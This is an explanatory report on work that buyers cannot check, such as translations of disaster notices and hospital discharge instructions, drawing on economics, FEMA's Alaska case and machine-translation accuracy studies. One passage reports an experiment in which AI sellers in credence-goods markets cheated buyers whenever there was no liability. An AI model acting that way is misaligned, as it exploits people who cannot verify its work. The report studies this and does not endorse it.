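# Work that the buyer cannot check and its recipients must rely on: translation, patient information and accessibility

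## Who pays, who reads and who can detect which errors

Public bodies, hospitals and companies regularly pay for translations of letters and leaflets that nobody on their staff can read. They also buy sign language versions of announcements and software meant to make websites usable for blind visitors. These buyers have little way of telling good work from bad, and the people who depend on the work usually had no part in ordering it. Economists and translation scholars have studied this problem for decades, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have recently begun to study it too.

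A clinic might give patients a leaflet on using a blood-thinning drug at home. A growing number of its patients read only Somali, which nobody at the clinic can read. The manager sends the English text to a translation agency, pays for the Somali version and prints it. The clinic is the buyer because it commissions and pays for the work. The agency and the translator it hires are the producer, as an AI system would be if it wrote the Somali text. The patient who reads the leaflet is the recipient. The clinic decides who does the job and whether to pay, but it cannot tell whether the translation is good. This report uses "verification gap" for situations like this, in which the party that pays for and controls the work cannot judge its quality.

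### A market where good and bad work look alike

Economists call a product or service a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973, and car repair is the standard example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that the customer still worries after the car has been repaired and the bill paid. The clinic's leaflet fits this description. The manager receives a file in a language she doesn't know, and a year later she still cannot judge its quality.

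Underneath lies an information asymmetry, which means that one side of a deal knows much more than the other about what is on sale. For Pym, Grin and colleagues (2012), in *The Status of the Translation Profession in the European Union*, a study that the European Commission paid for, this holds almost by definition: someone who needs a translator cannot judge objectively how well the translator performs. (The buyer has an advantage of its own, since it usually knows better than the translator what the text is for.)

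One consequence is adverse selection, which George Akerlof described in 1970 for used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so the owners of sound cars keep them off the market. *Why are most translators underpaid?* (Chan, 2005) applies the idea to translation. Suppose two translators bid for the Somali leaflet. One plans to spend two days on it and check the drug terms with a pharmacist, and asks for 400 euros. The other plans to paste the text into a free translation tool and asks for 120. The two translations will look much the same to the clinic, so it takes the cheaper bid. A careful translator who loses enough jobs this way finds other work.

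Pym and colleagues turned the argument into a small numerical model. Buyers know only the average quality on the market, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the price depends on the quality they expect. If they expect 0.85, the price is 42 per unit of translation, but at that price skilled and unskilled translators together deliver an average of only 0.76. Buyers will pay only 40 for that quality, which lowers quality a little further, and the process settles at a price of 38 and a quality of 0.73. Skilled translators then deliver 0.86 and would earn 44 if buyers could identify them, so they lose 6 per unit. More demand does not reliably help, because a translator with plenty of customers is hurt less by losing a dissatisfied one and may put in less effort. The numbers are invented, so the model shows that the mechanism is coherent but not how large it is in any real market.

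Evidence from working translators is suggestive but limited. In a volume edited by Kinnunen and Koskinen (2010), Kristiina Abdallah reports on interviews with eight Finnish translators over several years. Half had left the industry by their second interview, one of them for a software job that paid 900 euros a month more. Adverse selection predicts exits like these, but low pay alone would also cause them. Abdallah declines to sort her interviewees into good and bad translators, so her interviews cannot show that the good ones leave first.

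Adverse selection concerns whom the buyer hires. Moral hazard arises after hiring, when the buyer cannot observe what the producer does and the producer serves its own interest at the buyer's expense. For example, a capable translator who is running late may leave the last page of the leaflet unrevised, and the clinic pays the same as for a fully revised leaflet.

In Abdallah's account, the agencies often cause the trouble. One translator complained that nobody would tell her whether a device was the size of a room or a palm, and the agency told her to go ahead and translate. Another said that agencies understood quality as fast and cheap work. Abdallah calls it triple moral hazard when buyer, agency and translator all go along with poor work and the reader suffers the consequences. She heard only the translators' side of the story. An earlier article, *Managing Trust* (Abdallah and Koskinen,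 2007), drew on interviews with six Finnish translators and suggested that a lack of trust may be the weak point of such production networks as a whole.

### Certificates, references and price

A buyer who cannot inspect the work looks at signals: visible facts about the producer that ought to go along with skill. Michael Spence worked out in 1973 when this succeeds. Let *w* be the extra income that a signal brings, *c*<sub>G</sub> what it costs a good translator to acquire and *c*<sub>B</sub> what it costs a bad one. The signal separates the two groups only if

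*c*<sub>G</sub> < *w* < *c*<sub>B</sub>

so that good translators find it worth having and bad ones do not. A supervised exam in which candidates translate real medical texts comes close. A skilled translator passes after some preparation, while an unskilled one would need years of study. Faking the signal has to cost more than it brings in.

Many signals in this trade fail the condition. Pym and colleagues describe an online institute that sold the title of Certified Translation Professional for 227 US dollars per language pair. It offered 22 pairs, but its training staff claimed expertise in only five, and it was unclear how far the exam tested language skills, if at all. If the exam screens nobody out, *c*<sub>G</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are both about 227 dollars, and the clinic learns only that the holder paid the fee.

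Signals can be expensive to acquire and still not help buyers identify skilled translators. In a second run of their model, Pym and colleagues assume that translators must pay for diplomas and memberships, and that these are so common that buyers can no longer infer anything from them. Skilled translators then need at least 40 per unit to cover their costs, but the market price settles at 27 and only unskilled translators remain. Pym and colleagues concede that the case is extreme.

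The main weakness of references is that many of the customers who write them could not read the translation, so they can vouch for punctuality and good manners but not for accuracy. *Status and technology in the professionalisation of translators* (Pym, Orrego-Carmona and Torres-Simón, 2016) examines ProZ.com, a large online marketplace where translators bid for jobs. Translators there could choose whether to show a customer's comments on their profile, and paying members always ranked above non-paying ones, whatever their expertise. The study also describes impostors who copied the CVs and certificates of real translators and used them to sell unedited machine translation.

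Price is an unreliable signal of quality because anyone can quote a high one. Bad producers would be deterred from doing so only if customers found them out and stayed away, which the verification gap prevents. The buyer's price is also a poor guide to what the translator gets. A subcontractor told Abdallah that her fee had fallen from about 50 euros a page to roughly half that by 2008. She had also met a lawyer who had recently paid a translation company close to a hundred euros a page.

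Signals still have some value. In French survey data that Pym and colleagues analysed, members of the national translators' association charged about 9 percent more per hour than non-members with similar experience, training and languages. Membership may reassure buyers, or better translators may be more likely to join. Australia is a harder test of signals because its certification system for translators and interpreters is among the most developed in the world. Deloitte's *Economic analysis of interpreting services* (2023), a report for the Australian government on spoken rather than written translation, had no direct measure of quality, so it used an interpreter's lack of certification, and delivery by telephone, as stand-ins for low quality. In the government survey it drew on, 33 percent of interpreters and translators said they were somewhat or extremely likely to leave the sector,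 though stated intentions are a poor guide to actual departures. After interviews with 35 people involved in the Australian market, Pym and others concluded that no certification system can be expected to counter all the pressures on it, including low pay and deceptive business practices.

Even these imperfect signals may be missing for the Somali leaflet. The 2012 European study found a general lack of effective signals for what it called "immigrant" languages, which are the languages a hospital or council is likely to need.

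### What each party can see

As in Akerlof's used-car market, the seller knows more than the buyer about the quality of what is sold. Unlike a car buyer, though, the clinic buys the leaflet for someone else to use. The clinic can read the English original and the patient can read the Somali translation, but checking the translation requires comparing the two, which often neither can do.

In economics, a principal is someone for whom another party, the agent, does a job. Abdallah calls the reader the "primary principal" in translation and treats the paying company and the agency as intermediaries. She argues that translators feel responsible to readers and that an implicit contract binds everyone in the chain. This is a plausible account of translators' professional conscience but an odd account of control, since the reader gives no instructions, pays nothing and cannot dismiss anyone.

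Fluency is how natural and well formed a translation is in its own language, and adequacy is how fully and correctly it carries the meaning of the original. A reader who has only the translation can judge its fluency but needs the original, or another source of the same facts, to judge its adequacy. For the leaflet, the errors each party can notice are roughly as follows.

| Error | Clinic (reads only the original) | Patient (reads only the translation) | Someone who reads both |
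|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | No, unless the characters are visibly broken | Yes, at once | Yes |
| Wrong language | Only if the script or the look of the words gives it away | Yes, at once | Yes |
| Fluent text, wrong dose | Perhaps, if the dose is in numerals; not if it is in words | Only if it looks absurd or contradicts the pharmacy label | Yes |
| Omitted sentence | Perhaps, if a whole paragraph or bullet point has gone | Rarely, unless the text breaks off | Yes |
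| Offensive tone | No | Yes, but may take it for the clinic's own | Yes, with a good ear for the language |

Gibberish is in the top row because it is the easiest error for recipients to detect. When a US agency sent unreadable disaster notices to Alaska, the agency saw nothing wrong with them. A wrong dose is worse because both the buyer and the recipient can miss it, and the more fluent the Somali is, the less reason anyone has to check it again.

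Recipients may notice fewer errors than the table suggests. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington helped a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. They saw four of her messages in Spanish, each with an English translation, rated the translation, and picked which of two pictures showed the place she meant. Two of the four translations contained errors. Some errors were merely clumsy, such as turning a stringed instrument into "a bristle instrument". Others were misleading. In one message, the speaker had stepped on letters and signs, but the English had "write", which pointed visitors to a picture of a wall of sticky notes instead of the correct picture of a floor.

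Visitors with high Spanish proficiency noticed every type of error, while those with some Spanish noticed the clumsy sentences but missed the errors of meaning. Those with no Spanish noticed neither, although English speakers the researchers had consulted beforehand could spot the clumsy sentences from the English alone. Misleading translations led visitors with little or no Spanish to the wrong picture more often, but the type of error made no significant difference to how confident people felt.

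The failure to find a difference among visitors without Spanish is weak evidence that none exists, because there were only 63 of them, about twenty for each of the three versions of the test. They also saw the Spanish beside the English, which may have led them to attribute odd wording to the original. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that recipients will object to every flaw they could in principle see.

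Some buyers can ask someone else to check a translation for them. Risku, Pein-Weber and Milošević (2016), in *The Task of the Translator*, cite an informal survey of technical writers who order translations of manuals. Around 40 percent checked the translations themselves, another 40 percent sent them to a branch office in the target country or to a native speaker in the company, and 4 percent used an outside proofreader. A manufacturer with an office in Madrid can close much of its verification gap by sending a Spanish translation to staff there, but the clinic has no office in Mogadishu that could check a Somali one.

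### Why complaints seldom reach the buyer

Patients who can see that a leaflet is gibberish sometimes say so, but complaining is difficult. A patient who needs a Somali leaflet does not read English, and the clinic's complaint form and telephone line are likely to be in English. The leaflet may give a number for appointments but none for comments about the leaflet itself. A recently arrived patient who depends on the clinic for treatment may not want to seem difficult, or may blame her own reading. Even if she complains at the front desk, staff there have to tell the manager, who has to tell the agency, which has to tell whoever did the work. Six of Abdallah's eight translators never had direct contact with the company that had ordered the translation.

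Some errors draw no complaints because nobody knows of them. If a sentence is missing from the Somali text, such as the one about avoiding aspirin, nothing on the page shows the omission. Patients at home also get no feedback like that in the museum, where the software showed visitors after each choice whether they had picked the right picture. Visitors who had been misled by a bad translation became less willing to use the tool again.

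The buyer therefore learns little from a lack of complaints. Suppose the leaflet gives the wrong dose and five of the five hundred patients notice, because the pharmacy label shows a different dose. If each of the five has a one in ten chance of ringing the clinic, the chance that nobody rings is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59 percent. Patients are also more likely to report errors anyone can see, such as broken characters, than the errors most likely to injure someone.

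Little of this has been measured. Deloitte found no centrally collected data on the use, quality or outcomes of interpreting across the Australian services it examined, although the federal government was spending about 65 million Australian dollars a year on interpreters.

### The difference from trusting a mechanic

People often rely on experts they cannot check, and it usually goes well enough. *The Economics of Credence Goods* helps to explain why. Ordinarily, the customer can see afterwards how much good the service did, even though she cannot tell whether it was the service she needed. A driver may never find out that her mechanic replaced a sound part, but she will notice if he fails to fix the brakes. Customers are therefore more likely to detect insufficient work than unnecessary work, and a mechanic who does too little risks a complaint.

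The clinic lacks that protection when it buys the leaflet, because the benefit or harm goes to the patient. Insufficient work, which a driver could catch, becomes the safest way for the provider to cheat. The buyer is more likely to notice bad work when recipients are also customers who can go elsewhere. A hotel with an absurd German website, for example, may lose German bookings and start to wonder why. Patients, benefit claimants and people under an evacuation order can seldom go elsewhere.

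When buyers cannot judge quality, the usual remedy is liability, a rule that makes the producer answer for insufficient work. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) compared human and AI participants in experimental credence goods markets where buyer and seller met only once. Without liability, AI sellers always cheated unless their instructions explicitly told them to care about the buyer's welfare. Human sellers cheated at relatively low rates, and most human buyers were willing to approach them. Between AI buyers and AI sellers, only liability solved the problem. These were stylised games, very different from a translation agency's daily business. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) notes that liability is hard to enforce in practice because fraud or negligence is often impossible to prove. The leaflet adds a further obstacle, because the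 clinic, which has a contract with the agency, has suffered no harm that it knows of. The patient who took the wrong dose has no such contract and may well blame the drug for her bruises.

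## FEMA's unreadable disaster notices in Alaska, and three other government mistranslations

In 2022, speakers of two Alaska Native languages could not understand the translated disaster notices that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had bought. Unlike the clinic's patient, FEMA had a contract to rely on, and it eventually got its money back. This was the first time that had happened in the agency's history, according to High Country News, a magazine about the American West.

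### From the storm to the refund

The remnants of Typhoon Merbok reached western Alaska in mid-September 2022 and wrecked homes, fish camps and hunting gear along the Bering Sea coast. About 10,000 people in the region speak Central Yup'ik, or Yugtun, and many of them learn it before English. Farther north, about 3,000 people speak Iñupiaq, a related language. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Assistance* (2023) explains that federal law requires FEMA to make sure disaster relief reaches people with limited English. The agency therefore wanted notices in both languages on how to apply for money.

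It ordered them from Accent on Languages, a company in Berkeley, California, which already held a larger contract with FEMA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security. The company had worked for federal agencies since 2004. Its website advertised a 100 percent customer satisfaction rate and recent work in Alaska "after emergency flooding", as the first news story on the affair noted, KYUK's *Lost in translation* (2023). (KYUK is the public radio station in Bethel, in the Yup'ik-speaking region.)

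Some of FEMA's translated notices for Alaska arrived two weeks late. More than half a dozen documents that should have been in Yup'ik were a jumble of phrases, with little a reader could use beyond a few dates. Where one English news release had "State News Desk", the translation had "when she said so, the dog ran farther off from the curtain". *'Your husband is a polar bear, skinny'* (Thiessen, 2023), an Associated Press report, takes its title from another of these sentences.

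Gary Holton, a linguist who had documented Alaska's languages for decades, recognised phrases from texts that the Alaska Native Language Center had put online. Ekaterina Rubtsova had recorded them in the 1940s from people on Russia's Chukotka Peninsula talking about their lives and customs. Someone had copied phrases from the texts and shuffled the order. The texts were in Siberian Yupik, a different language from Central Yup'ik, but Siberian Yupik speakers could not understand the shuffled version either. One Iñupiaq brochure used the syllabic characters of Inuktitut, a language of north-eastern Canada, although Iñupiaq is written mostly in Latin letters. Two Inuktitut speakers in Canada could not understand it.

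FEMA put the texts on its website and sent them to at least two radio stations and two newspapers. In October, at the Alaska Federation of Natives' annual convention, staff of Alaska's members of Congress received the faulty Iñupiaq text. Aides to Senator Lisa Murkowski and Representative Mary Peltola told FEMA that the translations had many problems. FEMA took them down and hired an Alaskan company to continue the work. The public learned of the faulty translations in January 2023, when Emily Schwing reported on them for KYUK. The station's translator, Julia Jimmie, grew up speaking Yup'ik but could not understand the notices.

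Reports differ on how much money was involved. A government database showed an order for $27,800, but according to KYUK's *Company to refund FEMA for botched Yup'ik and Iñupiaq translations* (2023), the order expired before FEMA had used the full amount. FEMA had paid $5,116.41 for translations into several languages, and Thiessen gave this as the sum to be refunded. Caroline Lee, the company's chief executive, gave High Country News a lower figure of $3,385.13, the part billed for Yup'ik and Iñupiaq.

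FEMA also announced that it no longer did business with Accent on Languages. Nine months later, KYUK's *FEMA under civil rights investigation after ‘unintelligible’ disaster relief application information* (2023) reported that a federal spending database listed nearly $480,000 in other FEMA contracts with the company, all opened since September 2022. It is unclear how much of that FEMA paid out.

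The same story revealed that Homeland Security's civil rights office, citing KYUK's reporting, had opened an investigation into whether FEMA had broken any law or its own policies, and whether there were "systemic problems" in its work with Alaska's Indigenous communities. FEMA's tribal affairs advocate had said in January that there were none. Another federal body, the Election Assistance Commission, had similarly published a voter registration form in Siberian Yupik that should have been in Central Yup'ik.

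The results of the investigation are hard to establish. KYUK's *Halong highlights questions around use of AI for translating Indigenous languages* (2025) credits the affair with changes in FEMA's policy. According to High Country News' *Can AI translate Native languages in times of disaster*, FEMA now uses only vendors based in Alaska for Alaska Native languages, and a second person must review every translation. Neither article mentions a finding that FEMA had broken the law.

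### When the company and FEMA knew

According to Lee's public statement, as summarised in MultiLingual's *Gibberish translations marred disaster relief effort in Alaska*, the company responded in October 2022 by investigating, dropping the translators, refunding FEMA in full and supplying correct versions. Lee wrote that the company had trusted the translators in good faith.

October fits FEMA's account because the complaints from congressional staff arrived that month, but the refund is harder to date to October. On 12 January 2023 KYUK still described it as a commitment, and a day later Thiessen reported that the company would pay it and conduct an internal review. High Country News also reports that the refund came after KYUK's first story, and that the contract ended in January.

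Both parties probably knew by October, and the company dealt with its translators then, but the money was paid only after the story became public. The review announced in January may have been a second one. It is still unclear who produced the corrected versions, since FEMA says it gave the work to an Alaskan company. Both statements can be true if Accent on Languages handed in its corrections before or alongside that company's work.

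FEMA had reason to doubt the translations before October. Tom Kempton, a FEMA spokesman, told KYUK that he had been suspicious from the beginning and that the Iñupiaq texts looked "hieroglyphic" to him. The published accounts do not explain why the notices went out anyway. The notices were already late and people needed aid, which would have been a reason not to delay them for another check.

FEMA says that nobody lost aid because of the errors, and a state official said they caused no delay. They may be right, because people could also register in person or by phone, and Holton pointed out that many residents can struggle through the English. But FEMA can only count the people who applied, so someone who gave up after reading a mistranslated notice would not appear in its records as a person denied aid.

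### Where a speaker could have stopped it

A speaker of either language could have caught the problem at several points, mostly at little cost. The times below are estimates.

| Point in the process | Who could have checked | What it would have taken |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the translators | Any fluent speaker | A fifteen-minute phone call with each proposed translator |
| Delivery to the company | A second translator | About an hour per document to compare it with the English |
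| Delivery to FEMA | A tribal office or the Alaska Native Language Center | A few minutes per document to recognise nonsense |
| Sending texts to the media | A station's own translator, such as Jimmie | A question in the covering email and a day's wait |
| After posting online | Anyone looking for aid | A line in each language on whom to tell about errors |

Holton needed less than 30 seconds to see that the forms were copied. Anyone at FEMA could have compared the Inuktitut brochure with a page of real Iñupiaq and seen that the letters were different, without speaking either language.

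Suppose there were ten documents in the two languages and a reader charged $75 an hour. Two readers, each paid a one-hour minimum, could have skimmed all ten for $150, about 4 percent of the $3,385 that FEMA paid for the translations. A full comparison with the English, at an hour per document, would have cost $750, or 22 percent. These rates are invented, and finding readers in a region just hit by a storm might have been harder than paying them.

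The two checks require different people. Kristi Cruz, a lawyer who works on language access, warned in High Country News that agencies often rely on bilingual employees, who are not necessarily qualified translators. Catching a wrong deadline in otherwise good Yup'ik surely does take a qualified translator, but any fluent speaker can spot a sentence about a dog and a curtain.

### Whether a refund is enough

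A producer that cares only about money will take care if being careless costs more on average. Let *p* be the probability that someone detects careless work and the producer pays for it, *L* the penalty, and *S* the cost that carelessness saves. The condition is

*p* × *L* ≥ *S*

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from FEMA's order. A translation sells for 12. Careful work costs the producer 10 and careless work costs 2, so careless work saves the producer 8. The only penalty is a refund of the price.

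A careful producer earns 12 − 10 = 2. A careless one earns 10 if nobody notices and loses 2 if it has to refund the price, so on average it earns 10 − 12*p*. Care pays at least as well only if

2 ≥ 10 − 12*p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3

If the only penalty is a refund, the producer gains from being careful only when at least two out of three careless jobs are discovered.

That condition is hard to meet, because a recipient has to notice the error, the complaint then has to reach the buyer, and the buyer has to demand its money. If the chances of these steps are 90, 50 and 80 percent, the chance of all three is 36 percent, little more than half of what the condition requires.

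The required *p* is even higher if careful producers sometimes have to pay refunds too, for instance because a customer complains about a correct translation. If that happens on one careful job in ten, *p* must reach about 77 percent, because producers gain from care only to the extent that it lowers their risk of paying a refund.

A larger penalty reduces the detection rate needed to deter carelessness. If a producer caught being careless also loses future business worth 28 in profit, *L* is 40 and a detection rate of one in five is enough. A large vendor should care far more about losing a client than about a refund, since the other FEMA contracts that KYUK found were worth about 140 times the $3,385 (in revenue, not profit). But the threat works only if the buyer carries it out, and FEMA's spending records make that doubtful.

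The buyer can also raise *p* by paying for a check. If a speaker of the language can reliably recognise careless work, the refund alone would be enough if FEMA had a random two thirds of its translations read. With the penalty at 40, it would need to have only one in five read. FEMA now requires a second review of every translation. How well this works depends on whether the reviewer is independent of the vendor and has time to read properly.

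This analysis does not assume that Accent on Languages set out to cheat. Tara Sweeney, a former assistant secretary of Indian Affairs, called the work fraud, while Lee says that the company's translators broke its trust. By Lee's account, the translators and the company faced the same kind of trade-off. The translators saved the effort of translating but risked losing a client, and the company saved the cost of a second reader but risked a refund. Each relied on the next party in the chain being unable to read Yup'ik.

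### Minnesota, Australia and Virginia

A mistranslation in Minnesota stayed up much longer. On 5 February 2024, the state's Department of Human Services posted a reminder on Facebook, in English and five other languages, for people on public health insurance to keep their addresses up to date. Two weeks later, Bee Vang-Moua, who directs the Hmong language program at the University of Minnesota, shared the Hmong version and wrote that it was so literal that no Hmong elder would understand it, and that parts of sentences were missing. A Hmong news page spread her post, dozens of critical comments followed, and the department replaced the text.

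By then the translation was at least fourteen months old. The department told Sahan Journal, which covers Minnesota's immigrant communities, that it had posted the text four times since December 2022 and had never received a complaint before. In April 2023 it had stopped using the vendor, LATN Language Solutions of Atlanta, as its main translator of public material, after employees and members of the public criticised other LATN translations. But nobody then reviewed the texts LATN had already delivered, and someone reposted this one by mistake.

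It is unknown whether a person or a machine wrote the translation. According to MPR News' *State agency messaging in Hmong gets lost in translation*, the department says it uses no machine translation and relies on outside services. That assurance covers the department's own staff, but a freelancer working for LATN might still have used machine translation, and LATN did not answer reporters. Lee Pao Xiong, who directs a centre for Hmong studies in St. Paul, says that he and his colleagues test suspicious translations by putting the English through Google Translate, and that some match its output.

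The department now sends its Hmong texts to a Minneapolis company, where a community member fluent in both languages reviews them. Reviews vary a good deal in quality. Xiong recalled an agency that offered him $10 to edit a legal document so badly translated that it needed redoing from scratch. He refused, partly because he did not want to be liable for it.

Somali readers fared worse. The phrase in the largest type, about not risking a gap in insurance, had become "Do not endanger your medical insurance with holes". The director of a Somali library could follow most of the post but thought nobody would understand that line. The Somali text was still up when Sahan Journal published its article. The department said it had no Somali speaker on staff who could correct it, and that it had dealt with the Hmong version first because more people had complained about it. It therefore prioritized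 corrections by the number of complaints rather than the seriousness of the error.

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, Australia's Department of Home Affairs commissioned translators for its official fact sheets but ran parts of its website through Google Translate. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported this in November, drawing on government documents, and the American Translators Association summarised the report. Critics said that the software had turned important health messages into nonsense. The head of a federation of ethnic community councils warned that one missing letter could turn "stay at home" into "do not stay at home", but his example was hypothetical.

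The department defended machine translation as a way to get information to people quickly. Its critics gave this argument too little credit, because in the first weeks of an epidemic a rough translation may be more useful than a perfect one that arrives a month later. Speed is a weaker reason for leaving machine-translated health advice on an official site without having anyone read it. The summary doesn't include the dates when the faulty passages were posted or removed, so it is unclear how long each one stayed up. The department's use of the software became public months after it began.

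In January 2021, local newspapers reported that the Virginia health department's website, which relied on Google Translate for Spanish, had described the COVID-19 vaccine as "not necessary" where the English was "not required". The Spanish word *necesario* can have either meaning, and *obligatorio* would have made clear that the sentence was about the law. The wording was probably online for weeks rather than months, since US vaccination had begun only in mid-December. Reporters, not health officials, brought the error to public attention, and the department corrected it.

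The Virginia sentence was grammatical, fitted the surrounding text and matched what many people were saying about the vaccine at the time. A Spanish speaker with no access to the English had no reason to suspect a mistake. She could reasonably have concluded that the health department did not think she needed to be vaccinated.

### Newer cases

Recent cases mostly involve AI. In February 2025, automatic subtitles based on Google Translate at Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, replaced the Japanese name of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with the Chinese one. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), an interpreter's blog post, says that NHK had to discontinue the service. The subtitle would have looked normal to viewers who did not know about the dispute.

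Canada has the closest parallel inside a government. The Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026) announced in June that the whole federal public service now had an AI translation tool. By November, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported a large number of errors in the tool's first six months. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how much text the tool translated. Canada can find mistakes more easily than most buyers because many of its public servants read both official languages, English and French.

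The question arose again in western Alaska in October 2025, when the remnants of Typhoon Halong displaced more than 1,500 people. Prisma International, a Minneapolis company that combines AI with human translators and had contracted with FEMA more than 30 times, advertised for speakers of Yup'ik and Iñupiaq. FEMA would not say whether it planned to use the company, and did not directly answer a question from High Country News about rules on AI. Jimmie, whom Prisma had contacted, doubted that AI could cope with the complexity of Yup'ik. The Alaska Bar Association's *Resources for those Impacted by Typhoon Halong* gave the names and numbers of two FEMA employees to contact if someone had asked for an interpreter or translator and not received one. These contacts are less obviously useful to someone who received a bad translation.

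### Nonsense and plausible errors

Readers recognise nonsense at once but may not report it. Jimmie had seen poor translations before the storm and had never thought to find out who made them. Minnesota's Hmong post drew no complaints the first three times. Vang-Moua gives her students extra credit for photographing bad Hmong translations and writing to whoever put them up, which suggests that people seldom do this unprompted.

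A buyer may keep relying on a translation even after seeing that it is nonsense. In December 2018 a Pennsylvania state trooper used Google Translate on his phone to question a driver who spoke only Spanish. According to rpstranslations, one of the driver's answers came out in English as a string of words about a bear, a girl and a suitcase. Although the trooper had professionally translated consent forms in his car, he went on to ask the driver for consent to a search. The courts threw out the evidence.

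Still, an unreadable translation is less harmful than a plausible but wrong one in one respect, because nobody acts on it. The Alaskans who opened FEMA's notices knew that they had not learned how to apply for aid, and could ask someone else. Readers may believe a plausible error or act on it. In 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted on Facebook a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's software translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested him before any officer who knew Arabic had read the caption, and questioned him for hours.

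That same year a Kansas trooper used Google Translate to ask a driver whether he could search his car. The translation used the Spanish verb *buscar*, which usually means to look for something, so the question came closer to "Can I find the car?". The driver said yes. Because that answer made sense, the trooper had no reason to check the translation, and the problem emerged only in a court case with professional interpreters. A federal judge suppressed the evidence, about 14 pounds of drugs, because the driver had not clearly consented.

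Plausible errors weaken the incentive to take care because they are harder to catch. If recipients and buyers together catch only one in ten, a careless producer in the example above earns 8.8 on average and a careful one earns 2. To make care pay, the penalty would have to be 80, more than six times the price of the translation. Better software can make the problem worse if it removes nonsense faster than it removes errors of meaning. Today, the producer of FEMA's notices might paste the English into an AI system and deliver fluent Yup'ik with the wrong deadline. Jimmie, reading it without the English, might well broadcast it.

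## Hospital discharge instructions translated by AI, and the US rule on human review

Errors like a wrong deadline in fluent Yup'ik are hard to count in government notices, because hardly anyone compares the translation with the original. Medical researchers have made that comparison for hospital discharge instructions, the written advice that patients take home from a ward or an emergency department. These instructions usually cover the diagnosis, medicines and doses, follow-up appointments, and the symptoms for which the patient should return. Doctors write part of the text for the individual patient and take the rest from templates.

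Once the patient is home, nobody checks whether she is following the right advice. *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025) describes an instruction to alert the doctor to a weight gain of more than 5 pounds. Google Translate changed pounds to kilograms but kept the 5, which raised the limit to about 11 pounds. Fast weight gain can mean that fluid is building up in the body, but a patient who had gained 8 pounds and followed the translation would not call. The wrong limit looks like one a doctor might choose, and the doctor who wrote the original cannot read the translation.

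### Errors that patients notice and errors that they follow

Nigatu and colleagues tested Google Translate on Amharic and Tigrinya. Millions of people in Ethiopia and Eritrea speak these languages, but little digital text exists in them for training software. The test used 500 sentences for each language, half from World Health Organization documents and half from a Boston hospital's discharge summaries. A native speaker of each language judged whether the translation kept the meaning and how much clinical risk any error posed. A physician who speaks both languages then checked the judgements.

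The software failed to preserve the meaning of 46.6 percent of the discharge sentences and 38.5 percent of the general health sentences. Nearly 8 percent of the faulty Amharic discharge sentences had an error that could threaten the patient's life. The researchers chose sentences partly for their medical terms and deliberately included some that Google Translate handled badly, so the software would probably do better on ordinary instructions, and the kinds of error are more informative than the rates.

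Some of the errors are absurd. "Apply gauze dressing" became an instruction to wear gasoline cloth, and "wean down this medication" became an instruction to cut off breasts. Patients would notice that something was wrong but wouldn't know what the doctor had meant. In Tigrinya, "antibiotics" regularly came out as "insecticide". Most people would refuse to swallow insecticide, so they might not take their antibiotics.

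Other errors give the reader no warning. The Tigrinya translation said "coughing" instead of "fever" and "vomiting" instead of "diarrhea", so a parent whose child had a high fever but no cough might see no reason to go back to the hospital. One sentence described a disease as improving when it had been progressing over the week. An order for "strict non-weight bearing", which means keeping all weight off an injured leg, was translated without the "non". One Amharic sentence kept the dose of 500 mg twice a day for seven days but left out the name of the drug, amoxicillin, so a patient with two medicines would have to guess which one to take that way.

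The researchers also tried to prevent errors without changing the translation software. They either had a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, rephrase the English in simpler words or translated through Arabic, which is related to both languages and which Google Translate handles better. Going through Arabic corrected the sentence about the progressing disease and cut high-risk errors in Tigrinya discharge sentences by 6.8 percentage points. Rephrasing cut them by 3.6 points in Amharic but introduced new errors, such as changing "stump" to "remaining part of your hand" when the original did not mention which limb the patient had lost. Neither method helped where the software lacked the medical term, so "antibiotics" was still translated as "insecticide", and clearer sentences can make such errors more convincing.

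### How often the translations are wrong

Early studies tested Google Translate. In 2019 Elaine Khoong and colleagues found inaccuracies in 8 percent of its Spanish translations and 19 percent of its Chinese ones, according to *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate*. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021), Taira, Kreger and colleagues asked native speakers to rate translations of 20 common phrases in seven languages. Accuracy ranged from 94 percent in Spanish to 55 percent in Armenian. According to HealthDay, Ryan Brewster and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google Translate and ChatGPT did about as well as professionals on standard paediatric instructions in Spanish and Portuguese but had considerable shortcomings in Haitian Creole.

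In 2025 Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate on emergency department instructions written for individual patients. Both tools translated at least 90 percent of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese, but did less well in Russian. ChatGPT-4 was generally better, especially in Chinese and Russian. At 90 percent accuracy per sentence, a ten-sentence instruction has only a 35 percent chance (0.9<sup>10</sup>) of containing no errors, if errors are independent. Most of the errors must have been harmless, because Kong and colleagues put the potential for clinical harm at 6 percent or less. In an emergency department that sends 50 such patients home each week, 6 percent would still be three people.

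The most detailed error counts come from Seattle Children's Hospital. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, divided 34 instructions that the hospital had issued, with a median length of 243 words, into 148 short sections. Azure AI Translator, a Microsoft system built only for translation, and professional translators each translated the instructions into four languages. Other professional translators scored both versions against the English without being told which was which. When they could not tell whether an error mattered clinically, two paediatricians decided.

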